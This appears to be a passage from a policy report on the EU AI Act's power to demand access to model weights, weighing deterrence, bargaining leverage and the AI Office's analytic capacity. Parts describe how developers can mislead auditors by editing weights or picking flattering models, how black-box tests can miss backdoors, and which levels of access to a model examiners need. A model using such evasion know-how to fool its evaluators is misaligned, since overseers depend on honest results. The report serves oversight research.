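An agency can partly escape this logic by committing in advance to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a few inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, facing an opponent who can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the opponent obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

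Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over four periods, and the opponent's penalty for being caught in a breach equals its reward for getting away with one. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit with a probability of one fifth in the first period. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to one quarter in the second period, one third in the third and certainty in the last. After the visit, the opponent can commit breaches without being inspected, so an agency that can carry out only one deep examination deters breaches only until it does so. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for leaving the power unused.

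But in von Stengel's model, the inspector always catches a violation that happens during a visit, which an agency with little analytic capacity cannot do. If the invented example had fifteen providers, the Commission would have to commit to slightly more than two examinations a year at a detection rate of 0.5, costing about €4 million. At a rate of 0.1, it would need more than ten, costing over €20 million.

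Article 92 is also poorly suited to random checks, because the AI Office can check compliance only after the provider's information has proved insufficient. The Office might base a programme of regular checks on its power to investigate systemic risks, but it has not announced a schedule that could deter providers.

### Refusal is easy to prove

Supporters of the power can reply that the Commission can detect one breach, refusing access, without any analysis. If a provider misses the Commission's deadline for giving access, the Commission can fine it for refusing. Once the Commission has demanded access, the examination rate and the detection rate for refusal are both in effect 1. A provider then gains from refusing only if opening the model would harm it more than the fine would.

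A provider could refuse access if it feared the theft of its weights, or expected the examiners to find something that would force it to withdraw the model. Avoiding a fine for the hidden breach is not reason enough to refuse, because the Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing as for the breach. In the example, a guilty provider that lets the examiners in faces an expected fine of €150 million at a detection rate of 0.5 and €30 million at 0.1, compared with a €300 million fine for refusing.

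The threat therefore works well to deter providers from refusing access. But a guilty provider will let examiners in more readily if they are less able to find the breach, so the Commission would get access while the breach continued.

Refusal is harder to prove if a provider disguises it by handing over a model that differs from the one it sells. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) mentions this risk for audits in general. The Commission could check by running the model it received and comparing the answers with those of the public product. This takes computing power and competent staff but no scientific breakthrough. An agency that could not do this would not know whether the provider had complied.

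### False documents and insiders

A false statement is usually easier to catch than an unknown danger, because the examiner knows what to look for. If a provider falsely writes that it tested a version of its model in March and found nothing alarming, an examiner with access to its systems can search for the records and repeat the test. The examiner might catch that lie five times in ten, even if an open-ended search for hidden abilities would succeed one time in ten.

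Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A provider that deceived the Commission therefore remains at risk after the case ends, at least until the limitation period runs out.

Chou and colleagues experimented with small models that predict things like whether a borrower will repay a loan. They assumed that developers avoid outright lies for fear of severe penalties, but found that a developer could still mislead an auditor. One way is to edit the numbers inside a trained model so that one chosen person gets a different decision. On four standard datasets, the researchers could do this for every person tested except one, while a standard measure of prediction error stayed within 1 percent of the original. An auditor could not detect the edit by testing the model from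 outside, but could do so with the training data and code.

The developer can also train many defensible models and keep the one that gives the answer it wants. An auditor with all the data and code for the chosen model would find nothing wrong, because the code does produce that model. Only a plan registered before training would expose the choice.

Loan models are tiny compared with those the AI Office supervises, but the same difference probably applies. Deep access should discourage a provider from inventing a test result, but it does much less to discourage running twenty versions of a safety test and reporting the most flattering one, since every sentence in the report could be true. The experiments also suggest that source code and training records may matter more than weights for catching deception. The implementing regulation does not name training data in its list of access, though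 the list is open-ended.

Whistleblowers can improve the odds further. They exposed both Lance Armstrong's doping and the systematic doping in Russian athletics, as Westmattelmann and colleagues note in their survey. In the invented example, suppose an employee's tip raises the chance that a provider is in breach from 20 to 80 percent. At a detection rate of 0.1, an examination would still be worth only €1.6 million and cost €2 million. If the employee also explains which version or test to look at, and this raises the detection rate to 0.5, the value rises to €8 million, so most of the benefit comes from knowing where to look.

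Incident reports can have a similar effect. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the reports give the regulator evidence that a company cannot suppress by making its product hard to audit.

Tips help against deliberate breaches that several employees know about, such as a hidden test result, but not with a dangerous ability that nobody at the company has noticed. Recruiting informers from among the guilty isn't easy either. The anti-doping code offers shorter bans to athletes who help uncover violations, but the German athletes rated such leniency, like fines, among the less effective measures.

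### Keeping weights until the methods improve

If today's methods are too weak, the Commission could examine a preserved copy of the weights later. Similarly, laboratories have stored athletes' samples from every Olympic Games since Athens in 2004 so that they can retest them with better methods, according to the International Olympic Committee's page *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The storage period has risen from eight years to ten.

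Retesting found many more doping cases from the 2008 Beijing Games than the original tests did. *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies* reports that six of about 4,800 tests in Beijing were positive at the time, as were seven of about 5,000 at the 2012 London Games. The IOC (2017) selected 1,053 Beijing samples for retesting and found 65 further cases, five from retests in 2009 and 60 from retests in 2016, although *Institutional initiatives* counts only 54.

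The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program London 2012* (2022) reports 2,727 retested samples, 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals. In most of these cases, laboratories found long-lasting traces of anabolic steroids using a method that did not exist in 2012. Officials chose samples partly by risk, so the share of positives is weak evidence of how common doping was among athletes in general.

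These figures show that later analysis can detect cheating, but not that it deters people from cheating. The athletes who failed the retests had doped even though the IOC was already storing samples. An earlier study cited by Westmattelmann and colleagues found that athletes saw later retesting as half as strong a deterrent as prompt detection.

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of athletes who weigh prize money against the risk of punishment. Doping fell when authorities stored more samples for longer, though each increase achieved less than the one before. But the researchers assumed that the detection rate of retests would rise from 20 to 40 percent over eight periods, so the result partly follows from that assumption. They also point out that longer storage makes punishment more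 certain but slower, and that slow punishment deters less.

Testing preserved AI models years later could still deter breaches. Suppose that in the invented example the detection rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 within four years, and the provider can earn 10 percent a year on its money. A fine of €300 million in four years is then equivalent to about €205 million today. To deter a breach, the Commission would need to examine 19.5 percent of the preserved models, compared with 66.7 percent if it examined them now. An examiner can also copy weights and test them as often as necessary, whereas the IOC has to ration its urine samples because each test uses some up.

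But the comparison fails in several places. Anti-doping officials collect and keep the samples themselves. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model but does not oblige the provider to keep old versions, and a copy the provider made could be the wrong one. The weights are also only part of what the public used. A finished product may include filters, hidden instructions and connections to other software, and the examiner would need these to reproduce its behaviour. Finally, a fine in 2030 does not undo the harm a model caused in 2026, whereas the IOC can give a medal to another athlete.

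The most serious difference is legal. A banned substance in an athlete's sample is itself a violation, and the London retests looked for substances already prohibited in 2012. The Act instead requires providers to assess and reduce risks, so a dangerous ability in a model is not in itself a breach. If a method invented in 2030 reveals such an ability in a model from 2026, the provider can argue that nobody could have found it at the time.

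Preserved weights would therefore be most useful for exposing a false statement of fact. If a provider had written in 2026 that its model could not complete a particular hacking test, the Commission could repeat that test on the same weights years later and would have little need to argue about what the provider should have known.

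## The view that the power is a bargaining lever

The power's strength as a bargaining lever depends on how much a provider dislikes being examined, whereas deterrence depends on what examiners would find. Even a clumsy examination takes up engineers' time and exposes trade secrets, so a provider may prefer to concede something else.

On this view, the power can have a substantial effect without any access decision, because it influences what companies agree to in meetings.

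### Settling in the shadow of a power

The best-known account of how law shapes private deals, Mnookin and Kornhauser's *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), is about divorce. It estimated that probably fewer than a tenth of American divorces involved a dispute that the couple fought out in court. It argued that the law still influenced the other settlements, because the order a judge would make if talks failed gave each spouse "bargaining chips". If the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month, a father who wanted more time with his children could offer the mother a larger share of the property. No judge would have ordered that exchange, but the order a judge was likely to make would affect how much property he had to offer.

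Article 92 changes what happens when talks between a provider and the AI Office fail. Before August 2026, a provider could refuse access to its model without facing an immediate fine. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even through a dataset summary that was already mandatory, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. This reluctance would be expected while the Office lacked enforcement powers, but some smaller providers had been forthcoming under the same rules, so the missing powers cannot be the whole explanation.

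The extent of the law's influence on such talks is less certain than the famous phrase suggests. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, calls it "an open question". It hypothesizes that the influence varies with how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information. AI companies have lawyers who read draft regulations clause by clause, so the law probably affects them more than it affects a divorcing couple.

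Agencies also bargain with powers they hardly ever use. *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (Daniels, 2012) gives the example of the American EPA, which can veto permits to dredge or fill wetlands. It vetoed only 13 between 1972 and 2010, while the Army Corps of Engineers processed more than 1.3 million applications between 1988 and 2010 alone. Daniels concluded as a law student that the veto hardly mattered, but a few months into practice worked on a case in which the EPA's threat to use it drove the whole settlement.

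Yale Law School held out for longer. It barred military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress allowed the Defense Department to cut off a whole university's federal funding over such a ban, which put about $300 million a year at risk for Yale. The law school went to court, lost, and let the recruiters in from 2007. Daniels points out that complying took little more than scheduling a room or setting up a table. Even so, the government needed a very large threat and several years to win this very small concession, partly because giving in was politically damaging. AI providers have a similar worry, since a company that opens its model to the EU may face the same demand from other governments.

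Daniels chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so they do not show how often such threats succeed. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled when they should succeed, using a regulator and a polluter who negotiate under the threat of a new law. In their model, when there is a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm will accept roughly any clean-up that costs it less than the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the chance that the law will pass. There is room for a deal because a firm that can choose its own methods can often clean up at a lower cost.

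The more likely legislation is, the more the firm generally agrees to clean up, and if legislation is likely enough, the firm may agree to the ideal amount. But even a weak threat of legislation produces some agreement. A promise from an AI provider is therefore poor evidence that the Commission has much leverage, unless keeping the promise would burden the provider.

Segerson and Miceli also found that agreements become less likely when several firms are involved, because each may leave the effort to the others. This is less of a problem for the Commission, which addresses an access decision to one named provider. Lobbying may be a bigger problem. In Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), the political process determines both the threat and the chance that it is carried out. An AI provider can likewise spend money persuading politicians that enforcement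 would hurt European competitiveness, and may find this cheaper than conceding anything to the AI Office.

### Dialogues and commitments

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured an agency's measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and the harshest sanctions at the top. According to Daniels, they argued that an agency willing to take small steps up the pyramid shows that it would take the next one too, and so seldom needs "the benign big gun" at the top. Daniels also cites a study of Australian business regulators that Braithwaite described in 1999. Agencies with very strong powers rarely or never punished anyone, while those with weaker powers prosecuted much more often.

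The AI Office has arranged its own measures in much the same way, with technical compliance dialogues at the base. It held these dialogues throughout the year before its powers began, to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. "In one important way, nothing changes in August", the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, because the dialogues would continue and, if anything, intensify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the AI Office's use of its formal powers is difficult to predict. If the lever theory is right, something important did change in August, because the same people were now holding the same meetings with formal powers they could use as leverage.

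Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that signed the Code of Practice receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail, according to Christoph. This is already a bargain of sorts, in which a provider accepts the Code and gets lighter scrutiny. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, but most of the relevant providers accepted the Code before the Commission could fine anyone, perhaps because they saw the powers coming or because the Code was a convenient way to comply.

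The Act also gives the Commission a formal way to close a deal, since Article 93(3) allows it to make a provider's commitments binding. This constrains the provider but also improves its bargaining position. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) observes that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a borrower whom the courts could not hold to a promise. Similarly, if a provider's promise of new safeguards were not binding, the company could drop them once the threat had passed. A binding promise is therefore worth more to the Commission, which can concede more in return.

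Article 93(3) covers commitments to address a systemic risk, which a provider offers in the dialogue that precedes a corrective measure. It does not fit the most obvious bargain over weights, in which a provider agrees to write better documentation to avoid an access decision under Article 92. That promise would probably remain informal. The Commission could still repeat its demand for access if the provider broke the promise, and Schelling thought that many agreements hold because both sides expect to deal with each other again.

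### When a provider should believe the threat

Schelling was more interested in threats to do something that hurts both sides, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour, than in threats to do what a person would want to do anyway, such as matching a competitor's price cut. Once a threat of the first kind has failed, the person who made it no longer has a reason to carry it out, and the other side can see this beforehand. An agency that threatens to demand weights it can barely analyse is making this kind of threat. It would have to pay for security, staff and probably a court case, and would learn little.

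A provider compares the danger with the price of avoiding it. It should concede if

q × L > c

where q is the chance that the Commission will follow through, L is the provider's loss from full access and c is the cost of the concession. In an invented example, full access would cost the provider €100 million and the concession €15 million. The provider should concede if it thinks the chance is above 15 percent.

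The Commission, in turn, should follow through if

I + R > K

where I is the value of the information it would gain, R is what it would gain in reputation by keeping its word and K is its own cost. Suppose that the information is worth €2 million to the Commission, the reputation is worth €10 million and taking custody of the weights would cost €25 million. The total gain of 12 is less than 25, so the Commission would not follow through. A provider that knew these figures would offer nothing. If the examiners worked on the provider's own systems instead, the cost might fall to €8 million. The Commission would then follow through, and the provider should concede.

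In practice a provider has to guess the Commission's costs. Suppose it thinks that custody could cost the Commission between €10 million and €40 million, with all values equally likely. The chance that the cost is below the Commission's gain of €12 million is then 2 in 30, or 6.7 percent, which is too low to win the concession. If better staff and methods raised the value of the information from €2 million to €8 million, the gain would be €18 million and the chance would rise to 8 in 30, or 26.7 percent. Low analytic capacity therefore weakens the threat even against a provider with nothing to hide, because the provider doubts that the Commission would take custody for information of so little value.

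Fear of leaks works in the opposite direction, because poor security at the agency makes the demand more threatening. Suppose €20 million of the provider's loss comes from disruption and exposed secrets, and the other €80 million comes from a 10 percent chance that somebody steals the agency's copy, which would cost the provider €800 million. If better security cut the chance of theft to 1 percent, the total loss would fall to €28 million. The provider should then concede only if it thought the Commission more than 53.6 percent likely to follow through.

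Schelling noted that weakness can sometimes help in bargaining. One of his examples is "coercive deficiency", Arthur Smithies's term for deliberately spending an annual budget so early that the need for more money becomes irresistible. But an agency could hardly advertise that it might lose the weights. A leak would also be a scandal for the Commission, so the risk of one gives it another reason not to carry out its threat. And a provider could argue in court that an agency unable to protect the weights should not have a copy, which would probably be one of its better arguments.

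The table combines these figures, with amounts in millions of euros. Under supervised access, the provider in this example estimates that the Commission's cost is between 5 and 11, and that the risk of theft is 1 percent because no copy leaves the company. The last column is q × L, the most a provider should be willing to concede.

| Type of access | Commission's gain | Chance of follow-through | Provider's loss | Largest concession |
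|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody, weak analysis | 12 | 6.7% | 100 | 6.7 |
| Custody, better analysis | 18 | 26.7% | 100 | 26.7 |
| Supervised access, weak analysis | 12 | 100% | 28 | 28 |

Supervised access threatens the provider with a much smaller loss, but it gives the weak agency about four times as much leverage because the provider believes the Commission would carry it out. The advantage could shrink or disappear with other numbers. For example, if the provider's loss under supervision were only €10 million, a concession costing €15 million would never be worth making.

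The size of the fine for refusing also limits the Commission's leverage. A company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined at most €60 million, so it would rather refuse and pay than lose €100 million, unless it expected the Commission to go on to restrict its model. If it does not expect that, the most it can lose is €60 million, and it will concede only if the chance of follow-through exceeds 25 percent.

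A risk-averse company may concede more than these averages imply. Mnookin and Kornhauser discuss a proposal that equally suitable parents should draw straws for custody. On average each parent would get half of the child's time, but a parent who dreaded losing the child altogether might settle for less than half. A company that depends on one model may feel the same way about a small chance of losing its weights.

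### When a company calls the bluff

If one provider refuses and nothing happens, the others might stop conceding too. Suppose providers see a 30 percent chance that the Commission is serious. They think a serious Commission would act on 80 percent of refusals and a bluffing one would act on none, so they put the chance of follow-through at 24 percent. If conceding would cost a provider €15 million and follow-through would cost it €100 million, it concedes, because refusing carries an expected loss of €24 million. Then another company, for which conceding would be much more expensive, refuses and suffers no consequences. The others should now put the chance that the Commission is serious at about 8 percent and the chance of follow-through at about 6 percent. Their expected loss from refusing falls to about €6 million, so they no longer have a reason to concede.

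Daniels describes something like this at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting and telecoms regulator. The FCC can revoke a broadcaster's licence, but it has historically been unwilling to do so over programme content. Each time it declined to act, its next threat became harder to believe. The AI Office deals with a small number of companies that watch each other closely, so backing down publicly even once could damage its position with all of them.

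Schelling's remedy was to break a large threat into a series of small ones. A government that threatens to end all foreign aid over some misused money may not be believed, since ending the aid would hurt both countries. A small cut for each misuse is more credible, and the first few cuts serve as lessons. The AI Office could similarly begin with documents, go on to tests through an API, then ask for internal information and finally examine the weights on the provider's systems. It could fine the provider for refusing at any formal step. The AI Office has more options than the American tax authority, which Daniels thinks has trouble using its power over nonprofit organisations because it can do little except revoke their tax-exempt status or leave them alone.

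Schelling recognized that providers' side of such a dispute can use small steps too. A company could send half of the documents a week late and the rest after a reminder, without ever refusing clearly enough to justify a dramatic response. Schelling advised leaving as little discretion as possible in carrying out a threat, because both sides will look for an excuse to avoid the unpleasant consequences. Article 92 leaves the AI Office a great deal of discretion, since it allows but does not require the office to evaluate a model.

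An outside body could partly offset this discretion. Schelling noted that a threat becomes more believable when the decision passes to somebody with different incentives, as when a driver's insurance company takes over a claim. The scientific panel cannot order an evaluation, but its experts do not have to protect the Commission's relations with industry or foreign governments. If they issued a qualified alert, the Commission would find it awkward to do nothing.

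### Whether agencies should govern by threat

The legal scholar Tim Wu defends agencies' use of threats in general. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argues that threats suit fast-changing industries, where the facts are unclear and still evolving. A formal rule written too early may be wrong and last for years, while doing nothing leaves the public without a say as the industry takes shape. AI is a strong example of a fast-changing industry.

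In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Jerry Brito (2014) replies that Wu has overlooked an obvious alternative, which is for an agency that does not know the facts to investigate them. Officials who know too little to write a good rule will also make bad threats, and their mistakes cost money either way. Brito's main example is a company that sold small magnetic balls as a desk toy and, in Brito's account, went out of business because of threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The example is complicated by the fact that children had been swallowing the magnets and suffering blocked intestines.

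Brito's alternative does not help an agency that lacks analytic capacity. Article 92 is already a power to investigate, and the AI Office might learn very little from an investigation. But Brito's point about mistakes still matters for what the AI Office should ask for. If it uses the threat to get test results, documents and time with a company's engineers, it learns more, and a mistaken request wastes some of the company's time. It may be acting on a guess if it instead forces a company to change how it trains its model.

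Wu also believes that companies can test a threat by ignoring it. Brito doubts this, citing warning letters from the American drug regulator. Companies that went to court over a letter faced the argument that the dispute was not yet ready for a judge, and in some cases the regulator meanwhile advised government purchasers not to deal with them. Article 92 is better in this respect, because a provider can challenge the legal basis of a formal access decision. But a hint in a technical compliance dialogue has no such basis, and a provider that gives in at that stage never gets a decision to take to court.

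### Deals in private

Outsiders may not know what a company gave up or why. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) examined how American officials pressured social media companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A federal court's ruling listed 92 relevant events from 2021, including 51 emails, 14 meetings, two calls and only 23 public announcements of some kind. Critics have called the court's account of the facts flawed, so the counts are a rough guide at best, but most of the exchanges were hidden from the public until somebody sued.

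Divorce courts show how little protection a later review may give. A judge is supposed to check that an agreement between parents serves the child, who has no part in the negotiation. Yet Mnookin and Kornhauser cite a Connecticut study that found uncontested divorce hearings lasted four minutes on average, and an English study that found courts changed the child's residence in only 0.6 percent of uncontested cases. When both parents are satisfied, neither has a reason to tell the judge about the deal's flaws. The public is in the child's position when the Commission and a provider settle, since neither gains by pointing out that the new safeguards are weak.

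Secrecy can also make the power less effective as a bargaining lever. Schelling explains that negotiators can pledge their reputation only if others will learn what they demanded and what they accepted. In the invented example, suppose a private negotiation cuts the Commission's reputation gain from €10 million to €3 million. Its total gain is then €5 million, which is less than the €8 million cost of supervised access, so the threat fails. The Commission still gains some reputation because the provider will remember whether the Commission backed down, but other providers will not know.

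Supporters of the dialogues can fairly answer that some secrecy is necessary, because engineers will not discuss the weak points of their safeguards if the details may appear in a newspaper. Álvarez Ugarte would allow informal pressure but require officials to record their contacts with companies and disclose those records regularly. The AI Office could publish what it asked for, what the provider agreed to do and by when, and keep the technical details confidential. This would make it easier to notice if the dialogues produce only "vague assurances", as Christoph warns.

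### Concessions unrelated to safety

Officials who can use a threat to obtain safety measures can also use it to obtain other things. In 2004 the chairman of the FCC, Michael Powell, told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms", among them the freedom to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Within a month the company had promised to stop and paid $15,000. Brito points out that no law or rule contained Powell's freedoms and that courts later found the FCC had no authority to impose such requirements. Many people would approve of the result, but the officials had obtained something the law did not let them demand.

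The Commission might be tempted in the same way. It could hint at examining a model's weights when it wanted a data centre in Europe, better terms for European publishers or a concession in a trade dispute. Even a reasonable aim can fall outside the Act's purpose. Officials might want a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, for example, for defending their own networks rather than for checking compliance.

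Schelling suggested countering this sort of extortion by restricting the agenda. If negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and automobiles, nobody can usefully threaten them over another tariff. The Act restricts the agenda to some extent, because an access request must state its purpose and reasons, and a court can compare these with the Act. But people often link matters that the law keeps separate. Mnookin and Kornhauser explain that in most American states a father may not stop child support because the mother prevents visits, and she may not prevent visits because he has stopped paying. Parents do both anyway, because it is quicker and cheaper than going to court.

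Large AI companies can resist regulatory pressure more easily than Madison River could. They can afford to litigate, and they can complain to their own government or release their next model later in Europe than elsewhere. Daniels's model of regulatory threats ends with the target deciding whether to retaliate. The ability to retaliate protects these companies against improper demands, but it also gives the Commission more to lose by following through on a proper one. The lever is therefore least likely to work on the companies best able to resist its abuse.

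## Whether agencies can analyse what they may demand

The signal, deterrent and lever views all assume that the Commission can demand more than it can analyse. Nobody has measured how often the AI Office would find a breach, so the invented detection rates cannot be replaced. But the office's staff, money and outside help can be counted, and research on AI testing gives a fair idea of which questions require a model's weights.

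### Staff and money

In mid-2026 the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen gave these figures to a Polish MEP and said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 people.

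Around the start of August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units, one for safety and one for regulation and compliance. About half of the office's staff therefore work in other units, which, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, promote AI in fields such as robotics and health.

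Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but Politis says the Commission expected about 40 posts in the two units to become available during 2027. If these are the same posts, as the numbers suggest, most of the new staff will arrive well after the powers began. Earlier hiring also ran late. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The office had apparently still not reached the planned total of 160 by mid-2026.

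Opinions differ on how many people it needs. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. The present staff of 71 is less than half of either number, and 40 more would bring the total to 111.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI but enforces no law, had about 250 staff in August 2025, 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The comparison is rough because the two sums may cover different periods. It probably overstates the AI Office's resources for studying advanced models, since the office's six units also do many other things.

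Low pay is only one reason the AI Office struggles to hire. Its job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruits must also be EU citizens, the office faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute pays more than usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. The AI Office has still attracted some good people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute.

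The Commission took especially long to find a lead scientific adviser, who is supposed to guide the testing of models. It advertised the post in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that the post was still vacant despite "dozens of applications". Alessandro Abate got the job at about the time enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Abate is a professor of verification and control, a field in which researchers try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. His experience is relevant, though such proofs are much harder for a large language model than for an autopilot.

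### Computing power and secure premises

Running a frontier model takes many chips, but not an impossible number. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and developers ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in a blind coding comparison, The Next Web reported. At two bytes per weight, it occupies 5.6 terabytes, so an examiner would need 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it.

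Renting 80 such chips continuously for four weeks, at €2.50 an hour each, would cost the AI Office about €134,000. Fine-tuning the whole model would take several times as many chips, although cheaper methods adjust only a small part of it. Computing costs should therefore not prevent the Commission from testing a few models a year.

Secure premises are a harder problem. The European Commission's page on the AI Office lists its staff, units and tasks but mentions neither a computing cluster nor a secure site. This is weak evidence, because an agency might not advertise such facilities. The EU part-owns supercomputers that are easily large enough, such as JUPITER in Germany, but many research groups share them, and a company would not want its most valuable file on a shared machine.

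The Commission can avoid most of this problem by not insisting on custody of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that examiners can do white-box work through a special API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers, or can work at the company's offices. Neither arrangement is completely safe, because an examiner who sees enough of a model's internal states may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and secure computing tools that would prevent this still need to become more efficient on large calculations. Supervised access means the AI Office doesn't need its own fortified data centre, but it doesn't fix the shortage of people who know what to look for.

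### Borrowed experts

The AI Office has tried to make up for that shortage, first by buying outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and wider social risks. The CBRN and loss-of-control lots were worth €1.8 million each and the cyber lot €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*.

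The contractors for these five lots run workshops with the AI Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and at what point a model becomes too dangerous. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, specifies that they also develop tests that stay private to the Commission. Privacy matters because a company cannot train its model to pass a test it has never seen.

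FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, which will write the biological tests, had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (SecureBio, 2026). Both organisations have expertise, but much of it is in knowing what to ask a model and judging how dangerous the answer is. Examiners can run such tests through an API, so the contracts help agencies more with black-box testing than with analysing weights.

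The Scientific Panel is the other main source of help. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their fields include testing what models can do, cyberattacks, companies' security and measuring computing power. The Commission's list of members includes Americans, Canadians and a Chinese researcher, so the panel avoids the citizenship rule that hampers the AI Office's hiring.

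But the Commission appointed the panel late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for the year from August 2025 until its own full powers began. It appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months into that year. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission) reports that by late November the members had contributed questions for requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but were still discussing the scope of their work on evaluations.

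Most members also work at universities. If each member gave the AI Office one day a week, which is only a guess, the panel would amount to 12 full-time experts.

Christoph warns that the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models is even smaller than the unit that supervises them, and the membership lists support this. Abate is the AI Office's adviser and also sits on the panel. Markus Anderljung, another panel member, works at GovAI, which belongs to FAR.AI's consortium. Seven members helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies. Adding up the staff, the panel and the contractors would therefore count some people twice.

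Other governments could lend experts too. The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI, and Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk. The American centre can lend little. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported on 9 November that the centre had no head and was moving closer to the White House. It also reported that critics feared the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry. The story's Spanish and Polish headlines add that the centre has stopped publishing reports. Washington also opposes international regulation of AI, so it is unlikely to send staff to help enforce a European law against American companies.

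The British institute has more people with the right skills, but it may not want to lend them. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the institute depends largely on companies' goodwill for early access to their models. If its staff helped the EU enforce the Act, companies might become less willing to give the institute that access. It could share test methods more easily than staff, since a method does not expose any company's secrets.

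### Questions that need the weights

Many questions about a model can be answered without its weights. Charnock and colleagues distinguish examiners' access to the model from the information they receive about it and the time they get.

Documents can reveal what the training data contained, which safeguards the company uses and how it ran its own tests. Full internal test reports are especially useful because a company can make a model look safer by reporting only results obtained with the safeguards on. Without these reports, an examiner may have to rely on the company's assurances. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

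To find out whether a model can help somebody make a weapon, an examiner mainly needs to question it. The answers are more informative if the provider supplies a version without refusal training and turns off the filters around it, because otherwise the examiner may mistake a refusal for an inability to help. This is still black-box access, and its main weakness is that nobody can try every possible input. An examiner may therefore miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

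Grey-box access makes some searches possible with far fewer attempts. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An examiner who can see only the outputs would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An examiner who can also see the probabilities behind each word could calculate how often the answer occurs from a single run. Charnock and colleagues also class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. It can bring out abilities that do not normally appear in a model's outputs, and a provider can offer it through an API.

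White-box access adds the ability to alter the model's internal states and to search them for signs of problems such as dishonesty. Studies the paper cites found that these methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questions alone miss. The three levels are based on existing literature and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave teams different access to the same model, so it is unclear how much more a typical examiner would find with each step up in access.

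The length of access may matter as much as its depth. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The Commission's legal power helps directly with this problem because the Commission can set the period of access itself.

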